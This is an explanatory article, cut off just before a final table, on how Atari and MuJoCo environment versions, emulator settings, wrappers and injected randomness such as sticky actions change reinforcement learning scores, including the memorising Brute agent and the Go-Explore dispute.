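# How environment versions and emulator details change reinforcement learning results

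## The software between an agent and its score

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Researchers mostly train and compare agents inside a second program, the environment, which takes in actions and returns observations and rewards. Two families of environments recur throughout the literature: games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, and simulated robots that run, hop and swim in the physics engine MuJoCo. A published score on either depends on both the agent and the environment, so a change to either program can change the score.

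Most of these environments share one interface. OpenAI introduced it in the Gym library, and the non-profit Farama Foundation now maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how it works. The reset function puts the environment into a starting state and returns the first observation. The step function carries out one action and returns the next observation, the reward, two flags that mark the end of an episode, and a dictionary of extra information. An episode runs from one reset to the next, and the sum of its rewards is the return. In an Atari game, the return is normally the game score.

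The termination flag means the task itself ended the episode, for example because the player lost the last life. The Hopper task also stops early if its one-legged robot fails to stay upright, according to *Repetition as Reinforcement* (2026). The truncation flag means something outside the task, usually a time limit, cut the episode off. A learning algorithm needs to tell the two apart because no more reward can follow a termination, but a truncated episode would have brought more if it had continued. Gym's original interface had a single "done" flag for both. According to the Farama Foundation's *v0.26.0 Release Notes*, Gym made separate flags the default in that version. The Atari software followed in September 2022, according to the foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026).

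### The mathematical problem and the settings that fix it

Papers usually state the agent's problem in mathematics, and the standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) defines an MDP by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over start states, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. "Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to predict what comes next, without the earlier history. A policy assigns probabilities to the actions in each state. Its value is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

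The published score leaves γ out. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, define it as the undiscounted sum of rewards over an episode, and they add that agents generally do better on this measure when they train on the discounted sum. (They also warn that a high score need not mean progress. In some games an agent can circle forever collecting small rewards and ignore what a human player would take to be the point.)

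Someone has to choose each of the five parts, because none comes ready-made with a game or a robot. Many of these choices are default settings.

| Part of the MDP | What fixes it in Atari | What fixes it in MuJoCo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States, as the agent receives them | Screen image or console memory; frame skip; frame stacking | Choice of joint positions, velocities and, for some robots, contact forces |
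| Actions | All 18 joystick actions or the minimal set; discrete or continuous control | Torques on the joints in the robot file |
| Start distribution | Random number of "do nothing" actions at reset | Random noise around a fixed starting pose |
| Rewards | Change in game score, often clipped to between −1 and 1 in training | Weighted sum of terms such as forward progress and control cost |
| Transitions | Game file, mode and difficulty; random repetition of actions; what counts as an episode end | Engine version, robot file, physics steps per action |

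Castro complains that researchers seldom write this mapping down, so a paper's theorem and its experiment may concern different problems. The ordinary interface makes the omission easy because reset and step bundle all five parts together. Gymnasium's maintainers have proposed an alternative, FuncEnv, which the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* (2026) describe as closer to the definition of an MDP. With FuncEnv, the programmer writes separate functions for the initial state, transition, observation, reward and termination.

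### The Atari stack

At the bottom lies the ROM, a copy of the program on the game cartridge. Stella, an emulator, runs it: Stella is software that reproduces the console on a modern computer. Above Stella sits the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which passes the agent's actions to the emulator and reads out the screen, the change in score and the signal that the game is over. Gym or Gymnasium gives the whole thing the common interface and an environment ID, the name and version number with which a researcher loads it, such as ALE/Pong-v5. At the top come wrappers, pieces of code between agent and environment that alter observations, actions, rewards or episode ends. (In tests of language models, the code that connects the model to the environment and feeds it observations and tools goes by the name of harness.)

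Even the middle layers involve choices about the game. The Atari joystick has nine positions, each with or without the fire button, which makes 18 actions. By default, most environments offer only the minimal action set, which contains the actions that have an effect in the game. Castro notes that this leaves 8 in Phoenix. People played Pong and Breakout with a continuously turning paddle, which ALE originally translated into discrete left and right moves, so an agent faces a control problem that human players never had. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page also lists modes and difficulty levels, which can change a game's dynamics. Space Invaders has 16 modes, and an agent normally plays only mode 0.

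Stella is deterministic, meaning that the same start and the same actions always give the same outcome. An agent can therefore use an open-loop policy, a fixed sequence of actions that ignores the screen. Researchers have added randomness to prevent this, mainly through no-op starts (a random number of "do nothing" actions at the beginning) and sticky actions (a set chance, usually 0.25, that the environment repeats the previous action instead of taking the new one).

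Laboratories have not always run the same code for these layers. *Gymnasium v1.0* (Towers, Terry and Kwiatkowski, 2024) describes how the versions split and were later merged. Researchers at the University of Alberta wrote ALE as a C++ library in 2013. Ben Goodrich of the University of Tennessee added a Python interface, and OpenAI copied that version, renamed it Atari-Py and built Gym's Atari environments on it. DeepMind made major changes to its own copy and published only some of them, under the name Xitari. Bug fixes to ALE therefore did not reach Gym's users. Some of those fixes changed the tasks themselves. The Farama Foundation's notes for ALE list corrections to Pong's minimal action set and to episode ends in Q*bert in December 2017, and to the end-of-game signal in Chopper Command in February 2022. ALE's original developers objected that results would not be reproducible, and they,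 DeepMind and OpenAI agreed to merge the versions. Gymnasium 1.0 completed the process in October 2024 by moving all its Atari environments to ALE.

### The MuJoCo stack

MuJoCo, short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact, computes how jointed bodies move and collide. DeepMind acquired it in October 2021 and made it open source in 2022. Python code reaches the engine through one of two sets of bindings. Versions 2 and 3 of the robot tasks need the older mujoco-py, while versions 4 and 5 use the newer mujoco package. An XML file describes the robot's limbs, joints, masses and motors. A Python class turns the simulated body into a task by selecting the observations, computing the reward and setting the conditions that end an episode. As in Atari, wrappers go around the task, and they commonly include the time limit.

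That Python class defines much of the task, including the reward. According to the formulas in *Fine-tuning Timeseries Predictors Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), HalfCheetah-v4 rewards forward progress and subtracts a penalty for the force the motors exert. Hopper-v4 adds a bonus for staying in a healthy posture. Humanoid-v4 has all of these terms and also subtracts a penalty for contact forces. Each term has its own weight. A programmer who edits a weight, or the test for a healthy posture, changes every future score on the task without changing the physics.

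The physics engine can also change while the task stays the same. According to the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page, the simulator's exact behaviour shifts slightly between engine versions because floating-point operations run in a different order and round differently. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) ran environments such as Reacher-v4 on six pairings of Gymnasium and MuJoCo, from Gymnasium 0.29.1 with MuJoCo 2.3.7 to Gymnasium 1.3.0 with MuJoCo 3.10.0. The environment ID does not specify the engine version, so a paper that reports only "Reacher-v4" could have used any of these pairings.

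### One action through the Atari pipeline

Wrappers carry out several steps between an Atari agent's decision and the next picture it receives. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.atari_preprocessing* shows the usual sequence. Suppose the emulator has drawn 12 frames and the agent now chooses "left".

The wrapper sends "left" to the emulator four times in a row, for frames 13 to 16, and adds up any rewards, stopping early if the episode ends. This repetition is called frame skip, here with a value of 4. The wrapper keeps only frames 15 and 16 and merges them by max-pooling, which takes the brighter of the two values for each pixel. It merges them because a single frame may lack a ball or an enemy that a human player would have seen. As Machado and colleagues explain, Atari games could draw an object on every other frame, since the glow of a 1970s television kept it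 visible in between. The wrapper works in greyscale and shrinks the merged image from 210 by 160 pixels to 84 by 84.

A second wrapper performs frame stacking. It joins the new image to the three before it, which came from frames 3 and 4, 7 and 8, and 11 and 12. The agent's network thus receives four small grey pictures, 28,224 numbers in all, covering 14 frames of play, or a little under a quarter of a second. Six of those 14 frames leave no trace in it. (Castro's formula for the same stack places the three older pairs one frame earlier, apparently a slip, since a frame skip of 4 puts the pairs four frames apart.)

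The order and number of these steps matter. ALE/Pong-v5 already repeats each action for 4 frames by default. If the wrapper also repeated each action 4 times, every decision would last 16 frames, so the wrapper raises an error unless the researcher has switched off the environment's own frame skip. Other differences raise no error. By default, Gymnasium's wrapper continues the episode when the agent loses a life and leaves rewards at their original size. The equivalent in Stable-Baselines3, a popular library of learning algorithms, ends the episode at each lost life and converts every reward to −1, 0 or 1, according to the library's *Atari Wrappers* page.

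### Why the agent sees only part of the state

A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Two identical frames can therefore require opposite actions, and a policy that sees only one frame cannot be right both times. Frame stacking fixes this because successive positions reveal the direction, but it does not recover the console's full state. Machado and colleagues note that the console's 128 bytes of memory, together with the joystick inputs, suffice to infer the emulator's next state. The screen shows only some of what that memory holds. In Private Eye, a game that spans many scenes, whatever the agent saw in the previous scene drops out of the stack within a quarter of a second.

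This situation is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP adds to the MDP a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation in a given state. An agent in an MDP can act optimally from the current state alone, but an agent in a POMDP may need to remember earlier observations to do so. Castro argues that researchers should treat ALE as a POMDP, with frame skip, pooling and stacking as partial remedies. Reward clipping also hides information, because an agent that trains on clipped rewards cannot distinguish an event worth 1 point from an event worth 1,000.

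Frame skip and frame stacking determine what the agent can know and how quickly it can react, though they look like conveniences that save computing time. Agents trained with different values for these settings face different problems, even if the papers reporting them both label the results "Breakout".

### Frames, decisions and hours

Atari papers sometimes measure time in emulator frames and sometimes in agent decisions, so readers have to convert between the two. The console runs at 60 frames a second, so a frame skip of 4 gives 15 decisions a second.

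| | Emulator frames | Decisions at frame skip 4 | Playing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual limit on one episode | 108,000 | 27,000 | 30 minutes |
| Atari 100k benchmark | 400,000 | 100,000 | 1 hour 51 minutes |
| Standard training run | 200 million | 50 million | about 38 days |

The documentation of EnvPool, a library that runs many environments in parallel, gives the same conversion for the episode limit. Machado and colleagues put 200 million frames at approximately 38 days of play. Castro writes "38 hours", but the arithmetic gives days, so this is a misprint. The 200-million-frame figure dates from DQN, the deep Q-network that DeepMind used to reach human-level scores on many Atari games in 2015. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) still reports its main results after 200 million frames.

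Frame skip also changes how far ahead the agent plans in game time. With a common discount factor of 0.99 per decision, a reward 100 decisions ahead is discounted to about 37% of its value. That reward is 6.7 seconds away in the game at frame skip 4, but only 1.7 seconds away at frame skip 1.

### Human-normalised scores

Raw scores cannot be compared across games, since a good score is 20 in Pong and many thousands in Ms. Pac-Man. Researchers therefore convert them to a human-normalised score, which is the agent's score minus a random player's score, divided by the human's score minus the random player's score. A score of zero matches the random player and a score of one matches the human.

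For example, *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) lists a random score of −20.7 and a human score of 14.6 for Pong, a gap of 35.3 points. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained a DreamerV3 agent, which learns partly inside its own model of the game, and measured an average score of −5.5. Its human-normalised score is (−5.5 + 20.7) / 35.3, or 0.43. Another agent in the same comparison, STORM, averaged 18.7, for a normalised score of 1.12. A Pong game ends at 21 points, so no agent can exceed 1.18. In games without such a ceiling, the ratio can reach the tens or hundreds and dominate an average across games.

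Castro points out that the "human" in the formula is the one games tester whom DeepMind employed for the 2015 work. Papers also differ in the reference scores they use. For Breakout, *Turning Sand to Gold* lists 1.6 for random play and 27.9 for the human, whereas papers on the Atari 100k benchmark commonly use 1.7 and 30.5. For an agent that scores 18 points, the formula gives 0.62 with the first pair and 0.57 with the second.

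### Three reasons why two scores differ

When two papers report different numbers for the same algorithm on the same game, the cause could be the environment, but it could also be the learning code. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) compared five popular implementations of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on 56 environments. Three reached superhuman scores in half of their trials, and the other two did so in fewer than 15%.

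The third factor is chance. A training run uses random numbers for the network's initial weights, for exploration and often for the environment itself. A seed, the number that starts the random generator, determines what those numbers are. *NASDAQ* (2026), which proposes a learning algorithm of that name, reports an average Pong score of −8 over five seeds for the older agent Rainbow after 100,000 decisions. The 95% confidence interval runs from −14 to −2, or from 0.19 to 0.53 in human-normalised terms. With an interval that wide, the effect of a change of environment that moved the score by three points would be indistinguishable from chance.

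To isolate the effect of the environment, an experimenter has to hold the learning code fixed, change one environment setting, and run both versions over enough seeds to distinguish the effect from noise. Published comparisons often fall short of this because switching learning libraries can also change the wrappers around the environment. A researcher who moves from Dopamine, Google's library of RL agents, to Stable-Baselines3 gets new learning code and, by default, a new rule for when an episode ends, so the resulting difference in score can't be attributed to either change alone. *Minari* (2026), which presents a library for sharing recorded agent experience, notes that a different time limit, wrapper or simulator version is enough to make scores incomparable, and that the recorded observations, actions and rewards don't reveal the mismatch.

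## Deterministic Atari games and agents that memorise them, 2013 to 2018

Determinism was one of the first properties of the Atari software to cast doubt on published scores. Early versions of ALE added no randomness of their own, so an agent could earn a high score with an open-loop policy.

Running more test episodes would not have shown that an agent had memorised its actions. When nothing unpredictable can happen, the screen carries no new information, so the best open-loop policy, which plays a fixed sequence of actions, scores exactly as much as the best closed-loop policy, which chooses each action from what it observes. Researchers had to change the environment to tell the two kinds of policy apart.

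### Why the games were deterministic

The Atari 2600 had no outside source of random numbers, such as a clock that games could read. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) describes how programmers worked around this. Many used a linear feedback shift register, a short routine that turns each number into the next one in a random-looking sequence. They had to write the starting number into the cartridge, which would have made the sequence identical every time, so they advanced the register once per frame, even on the title screen. Because a person takes an unpredictable time to start playing, the register held an unpredictable number when the game began. Other games derived their randomness from the player's moves. Programmers used these methods for the bat in Adventure, which steals items and hides them around the game world, and for the shifting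 enemies of River Raid.

Both tricks depend on a human player, because a program that sends the same inputs on the same frames will find the bat in the same place every time.

ALE also removed some variation present on the original hardware. Machado and colleagues note that resetting the emulator can leave timers, registers and memory in different configurations, depending on the game, and that ALE contains code to force a single starting configuration. Early ALE was therefore more repeatable than a real console played by a person. Such repeatability is usually useful because it lets other laboratories reproduce a result, but here it also allowed agents to succeed by memorising sequences of actions.

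### Agents evolved with and without noise

Hausknecht and Stone wanted a kind of randomness that would hurt memorising agents but not others. They reused two agents from earlier work, both produced by NEAT, a method that evolves neural networks by mutation and selection. Memorizing-NEAT had evolved in fully deterministic games, while randomized-NEAT had evolved with a 0.5% chance at each frame that a random action would replace its own, or about one random action every 3.3 seconds. They then ran both agents on 61 games with three types of noise.

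They first began each game with a random number of no-ops between 0 and 499, which could mean more than eight seconds of standing still. The memoriser's score changed in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero anyway. But the noise-trained agent suffered badly too, and Hausknecht and Stone judged the method too harsh. (Eight idle seconds may simply leave a player in a worse position, whatever its policy.)

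Hausknecht and Stone next replaced some of the agents' actions with random ones. A 0.5% chance per frame was enough to derail the agent that memorised action sequences. They suggested that researchers could lower the 5% rate used in earlier Atari papers and get better scores from their agents.

Repeating the previous action for an extra frame worked best because it hurt the memoriser's performance as much as random actions did but had very little effect on the noise-trained agent. Hausknecht later co-wrote the Machado et al. paper that developed this idea into sticky actions.

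The experiment was small, with each result coming from a single evaluation of the 61 games, and scores were rescaled so that games could share one axis. The results are therefore better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size. The noise-trained agent did worse than the memoriser in deterministic games and better in noisy ones, so a researcher comparing the two would have reached opposite conclusions depending on that one environment setting.

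Hausknecht and Stone also worried about where to add the noise. If the environment overwrites an action, it must either signal the change to the agent, which complicates the interface, or withhold information the agent might need. They thought the least bad option was for researchers to agree on a standard amount of noise, add it themselves and report it. ALE's developers instead built the noise into the environment.

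### How the Brute works

Some of the same developers had also written the Brute, an agent that only memorises. They mentioned it briefly in 2015 and described it in full in the 2017 paper by Machado and colleagues.

The Brute stores its experience as a tree of histories, where a history is the complete sequence of actions, observations and rewards since the last reset. The root is the empty history at the start of an episode, and each action leads to a longer history. The Brute treats every history as a separate state and carries nothing it learns from one to another, whereas DQN's network generalises by giving similar values to similar screens.

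1. At each point in the tree, the Brute usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally takes a random one. At a point it has never visited, all actions are equally unknown, so it picks at random.
2. When the episode ends, the Brute adds the new path to the tree. In a deterministic game, one sample of each branch is enough, because the same action after the same history will always have the same result.
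3. It then walks back from the last step to the root and updates the value of each action it took. The value of action a after history h is q(h, a) = r + γ · max q(h′, b), where r is the reward, h′ is the history that follows, and the maximum runs over the next actions b. Untried actions count as minus infinity.
4. It repeats the process, exploring less and less at points it has visited often. Later experiments therefore tend to alter the end of a good trajectory and leave its beginning alone.

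The value q(h, a) is a lower bound on the reward the agent could collect from that point, because the Brute has already collected that much once and, in a deterministic game, can do so again by repeating the same actions.

Suppose the Brute's best episode so far earns 200 points and ends at the 300th decision, when a missile hits the player. In a later episode, the Brute repeats the first 289 decisions exactly, makes a random move at the 290th, avoids the missile and finishes with 250 points. From then on it plays the new sequence. It has learned nothing about missiles and would have no stored response to one from a different direction.

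Trying every action sequence is impractical, since ten decisions with 18 possible actions each already allow about 3.6 trillion sequences. The Brute can avoid exhaustive search because, as its developers observe, individual actions matter little in most Atari games. Many slightly different sequences have similar results, so it is effective to follow one promising sequence and improve it.

### What the Brute scored

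Machado and colleagues tested the Brute on five games against DQN and Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST, an agent with no deep network that estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of hand-designed features of the screen. Each agent played for 50 million frames, with a frame skip of 5, all 18 actions and a limit of five minutes per episode. Its score was its average over the last 100 episodes of training. They then repeated the experiment with sticky actions at a probability of 0.25, so each agent was both trained and evaluated with them. The Brute and Sarsa had 24 runs per game and DQN had five.

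| Game | Brute, deterministic → sticky | Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST, deterministic → sticky | DQN, deterministic → sticky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 (−96%) | 4,173 → 3,411 (−18%) | 3,501 → 3,123 (−11%) |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 (−62%) | 2,098 → 1,851 (−12%) | 4,687 → 4,552 (−3%) |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 (−100%) | 32.1 → 31.8 (−1%) | 32.2 → 31.6 (−2%) |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 (−87%) | 1,340 → 1,204 (−10%) | 1,397 → 1,431 (+2%) |
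| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 (−90%) | 723 → 583 (−19%) | 673 → 687 (+2%) |

In the deterministic games, the Brute scored highest in Asterix and Space Invaders, and its Space Invaders score was about twice that of either learner. With sticky actions, it scored lowest in all five games. It could still build its tree, but the same choices now led to different histories, and it almost never returned to a long history.

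DQN's scores barely changed. Its largest loss, 378 points in Asterix, could be due to chance, because there were only five runs and their scores in the deterministic version had a standard deviation of 420 points. DQN also took some random actions during training to explore, so it could never rely on the game repeating exactly.

Sarsa's losses look more real. In Asterix and Space Invaders it lost nearly a fifth of its score, several times the uncertainty one would expect from 24 runs. Machado and colleagues describe the Brute as the only algorithm that sticky actions affected substantially, and compared with a 90% collapse that is fair. But the smaller effect was enough to reverse a ranking. Sarsa led DQN by 723 to 673 in deterministic Space Invaders and trailed it by 583 to 687 with sticky actions, though neither agent is a memoriser. On the full set of 60 games, the researchers compared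 their sticky-action results with earlier published ones and found lower scores for the two learners only in Breakout, Gopher and Pong. (Breakout and Pong both depend on moving a paddle at the right moment.)

The Brute's developers had claimed in 2015 that it outperformed the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. In the 2017 experiment it won two games out of five, and in Freeway it scored 1.1 points where both learners scored 32. Machado and colleagues say only that the earlier work used a different evaluation protocol. That difference may explain much of the gap, because an average over training episodes includes the Brute's failed attempts, whereas a test that let it replay its best sequence would not. The 45 wins show that an agent could reach the scores of the day without reacting to the game, so those scores alone could not establish that an agent had learned to react.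 They are not evidence that Atari scores in general came from memorising.

### Five ways to add randomness

By 2017 researchers had tried several ways to discourage memorisation. Machado and colleagues complain that this variety made results hard to compare, and they set out the strengths and weaknesses of each method.

| Method | What it does | What an agent can still exploit | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
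| No-op start | Begins with 0 to k "do nothing" actions, with k often 30 | A deterministic game after the start | Effect varies by game; none in Freeway |
| Human start | Begins from one of k positions saved from a person's game | A deterministic game after the start | Scores from different positions are not comparable |
| Random action noise | Sometimes replaces the agent's action with a random one | Little | One wrong move can be fatal |
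| Random frame skip | Holds each action for a random number of frames | Perfect reaction time | Ties every agent to frame skipping |
| Sticky actions | Sometimes repeats the previous action for another frame | Policies that seldom change action | Slightly weaker control throughout the episode |

No-op starts and human starts change only the beginning of an episode. With a maximum of 30 no-ops there are 31 possible starts, so a memoriser could learn one script for each and use the screen only to identify which start it had been given. Machado and colleagues report that agents like the Brute still do well with either method. In Freeway, initial no-ops have no effect, so a paper could report using no-op starts and still have tested its agent on a single repeatable game. Neither method stops an agent from triggering a bug with precisely timed inputs, as is possible in Q*bert.

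Human starts also complicate scoring. An agent can reach 21 points in a full game of Pong, but not if it takes over late in the game, when several points have already been won or lost. Its score therefore depends on which positions the researchers saved, and two laboratories with different saved positions will measure different things.

Random action noise replaces some of the agent's actions with random ones throughout the episode. This defeats agents that memorise action sequences, but it can also make an agent lose despite playing well. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life by jumping off the edge. An agent on an edge cube may choose a safe move and still lose a life because the environment replaced that move with a jump off the pyramid.

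Random frame skips, which OpenAI introduced in Gym, make each action last for an unpredictable number of frames within a set range. They never substitute a wrong action, and the chosen action still takes effect immediately, so the agent keeps its perfect reaction time. The agent cannot respond to anything that happens while an action is running, and its discount per second of play becomes random because its decisions come at irregular intervals.

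Sticky actions delay the agent's choice without substituting an action it never chose, and the agent can shorten the effect by choosing a different action. In Q*bert, for example, an agent heading for an edge can switch to "do nothing" before it lands, and the old movement will probably stop in time. If the environment imposed a random delay of fixed length instead, the old movement would continue until the delay ran out, whatever the agent chose, and would more often carry the player off the pyramid.

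Machado and colleagues also considered letting the game run in real time while the agent computes its next move. This would discourage memorisation, but scores would then depend on the speed of the computer and its connections. They recommended sticky actions for both training and evaluation. Bellemare and Machado (2017), in *Introducing the ALE 0.6*, add that sticky actions had already been introduced in version 0.5 without much publicity, and that agents can still reach superhuman scores with them. Although ALE includes the option, not every environment ID turns it on.

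### The arithmetic of sticky actions

Let s be the stickiness. At every frame the emulator repeats the action it executed last with probability s and accepts the agent's current choice with probability 1 − s. Suppose the agent has been moving left, now chooses right, and keeps choosing right. For "left" to persist for exactly k more frames, k draws in a row must go against the agent and the next must go in its favour, so the probability is

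s^k (1 − s).

With s = 0.25, the agent's new action takes effect immediately 75% of the time. The old action lasts one extra frame in 18.8% of cases, two in 4.7% and three in 1.2%. The 2017 preprint by Machado and colleagues defines sticky actions correctly but swaps s and 1 − s in the formula for these probabilities, giving (1 − s)^k s. That formula would mean an average delay of three frames, nine times the true figure, and they later corrected it.

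The average delay is the sum of k · s^k (1 − s) over all k, which equals s / (1 − s). For s = 0.25 this is a third of a frame, or 5.6 milliseconds at 60 frames per second, which no human player would notice.

Random delays break a script that needs exact timing, though. A script that changes action n times has a 0.75^n chance of running without any delay, which is 5.6% for 10 changes, 0.3% for 20 and about one in three trillion for 100. Under the experimental settings above, an episode could contain 3,600 decisions.

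Sticky actions rule out scripts that depend on precise timing, but a script that tolerates small delays can still work. Hausknecht and Stone point out in a footnote that repeating actions has no effect on a policy that only ever selects one action. For example, an agent that pushed the joystick up throughout a game of Freeway would play practically the same game at any stickiness.

ALE makes the random draw at every emulator frame, including the frames inside a frame skip. A wrapper could instead draw once per agent decision and apply the result to the whole block of frames. The two versions behave quite differently at a frame skip of 4, even though both have a stickiness of 0.25.

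| With s = 0.25 and frame skip 4 | One draw per frame | One draw per decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of any delay | 25% | 25% |
| Shortest possible delay | 1 frame (17 ms) | 4 frames (67 ms) |
| Average delay if the agent keeps its choice | 1/3 frame (5.6 ms) | 1 1/3 frames (22 ms) |
| Chance that a decision has no effect at all | 0.4% | 25% |

For a frame skip of n, drawing once per decision instead of at every frame raises the average delay from s / (1 − s) frames to n · s / (1 − s). The bottom row shows the larger difference, which is how often the agent loses a whole decision. With a draw at every frame, this happens only if all four draws repeat the previous action, which has probability s^4, or 1 in 256. The agent loses one decision in four on average when the draw happens once per decision. If a paper reports only "sticky actions, 0.25", readers cannot tell whether the draw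 took place at every frame or once per decision.

Sticky actions also add slightly to the state. The next outcome now depends on the last action the emulator executed, which the agent may not know because the environment doesn't report whether it accepted the agent's latest choice. Machado and colleagues wanted to keep this dependence as short as possible, and their design limits it to one previous action.

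### Sticky actions and the ranking of ordinary agents

The Brute is an extreme case, and few researchers would have published its scores as progress in learning. Most readers of Atari papers had more use for knowing whether sticky actions would change the ranking of ordinary agents. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced Google's library of that name, tested DQN and Rainbow with and without sticky actions. Rainbow combines several later improvements to DQN, and the library's version keeps the three that an earlier study had found most important.

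Sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both agents, although Rainbow seemed to do slightly better with them in Space Invaders. Rainbow beat DQN with or without them. Castro and colleagues took this as support for Machado and colleagues' recommendation and turned sticky actions on by default.

A second comparison in the same paper gave less clear-cut results. The researchers ran four agents, first with the settings from each agent's original publication and then with Dopamine's uniform defaults. The agents' relative performance looked much the same under both settings in Space Invaders, but it changed in Seaquest. With the published settings, C51 led Seaquest by a large margin and Rainbow finished ahead of IQN, but with the defaults, IQN led from early in training.

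This reversal can't be attributed to sticky actions, because the defaults also ended episodes at game over instead of at each lost life and changed several learning settings, including how much experience an agent gathers before learning starts. Castro and colleagues attribute the general change in the size of the scores mostly to sticky actions, but they did not isolate what reordered the agents in Seaquest. The two agents kept their order when only stickiness changed, which is reassuring for that pair, but little can be inferred from the wider comparison because several defaults changed at once.

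### Go-Explore and Montezuma's Revenge

In late 2018 the argument over determinism extended to Montezuma's Revenge, one of the field's best-known unsolved problems. The player explores a temple full of traps and must complete long sequences of correct moves before earning any points. Ordinary learning agents rarely got out of the first room. On 26 November, Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) announced a method from Uber AI Labs in *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*. The method averaged more than 400,000 points, compared with a previous best average of 11,347.

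In the first of its two phases, Go-Explore keeps an archive of "cells", which are groups of similar game states, and the best known route to each. It picks a cell, returns to it, takes random actions from there and adds what it finds to the archive. In the basic version, a cell was the screen shrunk to 11 by 8 grey pixels. In a version with domain knowledge, the program defined cells by the player's position, room, level and number of keys, which it read from the screen.

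Go-Explore returns to a cell by loading a saved emulator state. It could also replay the actions that led there, as long as the game is deterministic, but loading a state let it solve the first level 45 times faster. This phase uses no neural network. Like the Brute, Go-Explore collects action sequences that worked once and will work again in exactly the same game.

Unlike the Brute, Go-Explore has a second phase, called robustification, which trains a neural network to play from the screen using the best action sequences from the first phase as demonstrations. The researchers added up to 30 no-ops at the start of each episode, so the network had to cope with starts that no single demonstration covered. On Montezuma's Revenge, the resulting networks averaged 35,410 points without domain knowledge and 469,209 with it. Some passed two million, above the human record of 1,219,200, after the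 researchers raised Gym's limit on episode length.

Two days after the announcement, The Register (2018) reported the objection that the method worked only because Montezuma's Revenge is deterministic. Critics complained that Lehman and colleagues had tested their networks with no-op starts rather than sticky actions, the more demanding standard that Machado and colleagues had proposed the year before. They also complained that the team had explored in a deterministic game with saved states, then compared its scores with those of agents that had learned without either advantage.

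Lehman and colleagues largely conceded the first complaint. In a note of 3 December, they explained that they had followed the convention since 2015 and hadn't known of a shift away from it. They agreed that final tests should include randomness. They immediately tested their existing networks with sticky actions, and on 12 December they added results for networks trained with sticky actions during robustification.

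| Average score | Montezuma's Revenge, no domain knowledge | Montezuma's Revenge, domain knowledge | Pitfall, domain knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No-op starts | 35,410 | 469,209 | over 21,000 |
| Sticky actions in the test only | 19,540 | 72,543 | 4,655 |
| Sticky actions in robustification and test | 33,836 | 281,264 | 20,527 |

The middle row shows how much the networks had depended on exact timing. Sticky actions reduced the basic version's score by 45% and the domain-knowledge version's by 85%, even though both had trained with no-op starts and played from the screen. Passing a no-op test had not made them robust to delays within the game. After training with sticky actions, the basic version regained almost all of its original score. The domain-knowledge version remained 40% below its original score, though Lehman and colleagues thought more training would help. Every score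 in the Montezuma's Revenge columns still exceeded the previous record of 11,347, so the stricter test supported the claim of progress on that game but not the headline score.

The second complaint was harder to settle with an experiment because it concerned the benchmark's purpose. Lehman and colleagues argued that engineers often have a simulator they can make deterministic. They said that engineers who want a robot that reliably finds survivors after a disaster should not care whether it learned in a deterministic simulation, provided the final policy works in the real world. They also expected most applications of RL in the foreseeable future to require training in simulators, because learning agents need enormous amounts of experience and can take unsafe actions during training.

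The opposing view is that Atari stands in for situations that an agent cannot rewind. On this view, Montezuma's Revenge is hard because the agent must get back to a distant room in a world that does not repeat itself, and Go-Explore removed that difficulty before it started. Robustification began only once the route was known. Lehman and colleagues accepted that such problems exist and that they had not tested their method on them. They proposed separate benchmarks, one with randomness only in testing and one with randomness in training as well, and conceded that Random Network Distillation, a rival method, held the record on the second.

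That division seems right, because the two benchmarks test different things. The scores with sticky actions are good evidence that a deterministic simulator can help produce a policy that withstands noise, but they are no evidence that an agent could have found the same routes without such a simulator. Lehman and colleagues made a similar distinction when it favoured them. The announcement had said that no learning algorithm had scored above zero on Pitfall, and readers pointed out two earlier papers that reported such scores. Lehman and colleagues kept their claim on the grounds that both papers had apparently tested in a purely deterministic game.

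The team then added a policy that learns to travel back to a chosen cell, so Go-Explore could handle randomness throughout training and no longer had to load saved states. Researchers from OpenAI and Uber AI Labs also extended the method to every previously unsolved Atari game in the benchmark and quadrupled the best score on Montezuma's Revenge, according to VentureBeat's *How AI trained to beat Atari games could impact robotics*. By 2021, when a competing agent reached the same milestone across the Atari games, the Go-Explore researchers objected, as their own critics had, that it had faced easier, mostly deterministic conditions.

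## Atari environment names and the settings behind them, 2016 to 2026

Whether an Atari game in Gym repeats exactly depends on the environment ID used to load it. Gym's first Atari IDs end in v0 and include sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action. In May 2017, Gym moved to v4, which removed them. OpenAI warned that v4 would not exactly reproduce v3 results and that the random number generator had changed, and it told users to treat the NoFrameskip-v4 IDs as canonical. Machado and colleagues published their argument for sticky actions in September 2017, and the v5 IDs restored them in September 2021.

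The table gives the settings for Pong, and other games follow the same pattern. It combines the Farama Foundation's current list, the original v5 defaults, and the defaults of the parallel library EnvPool.

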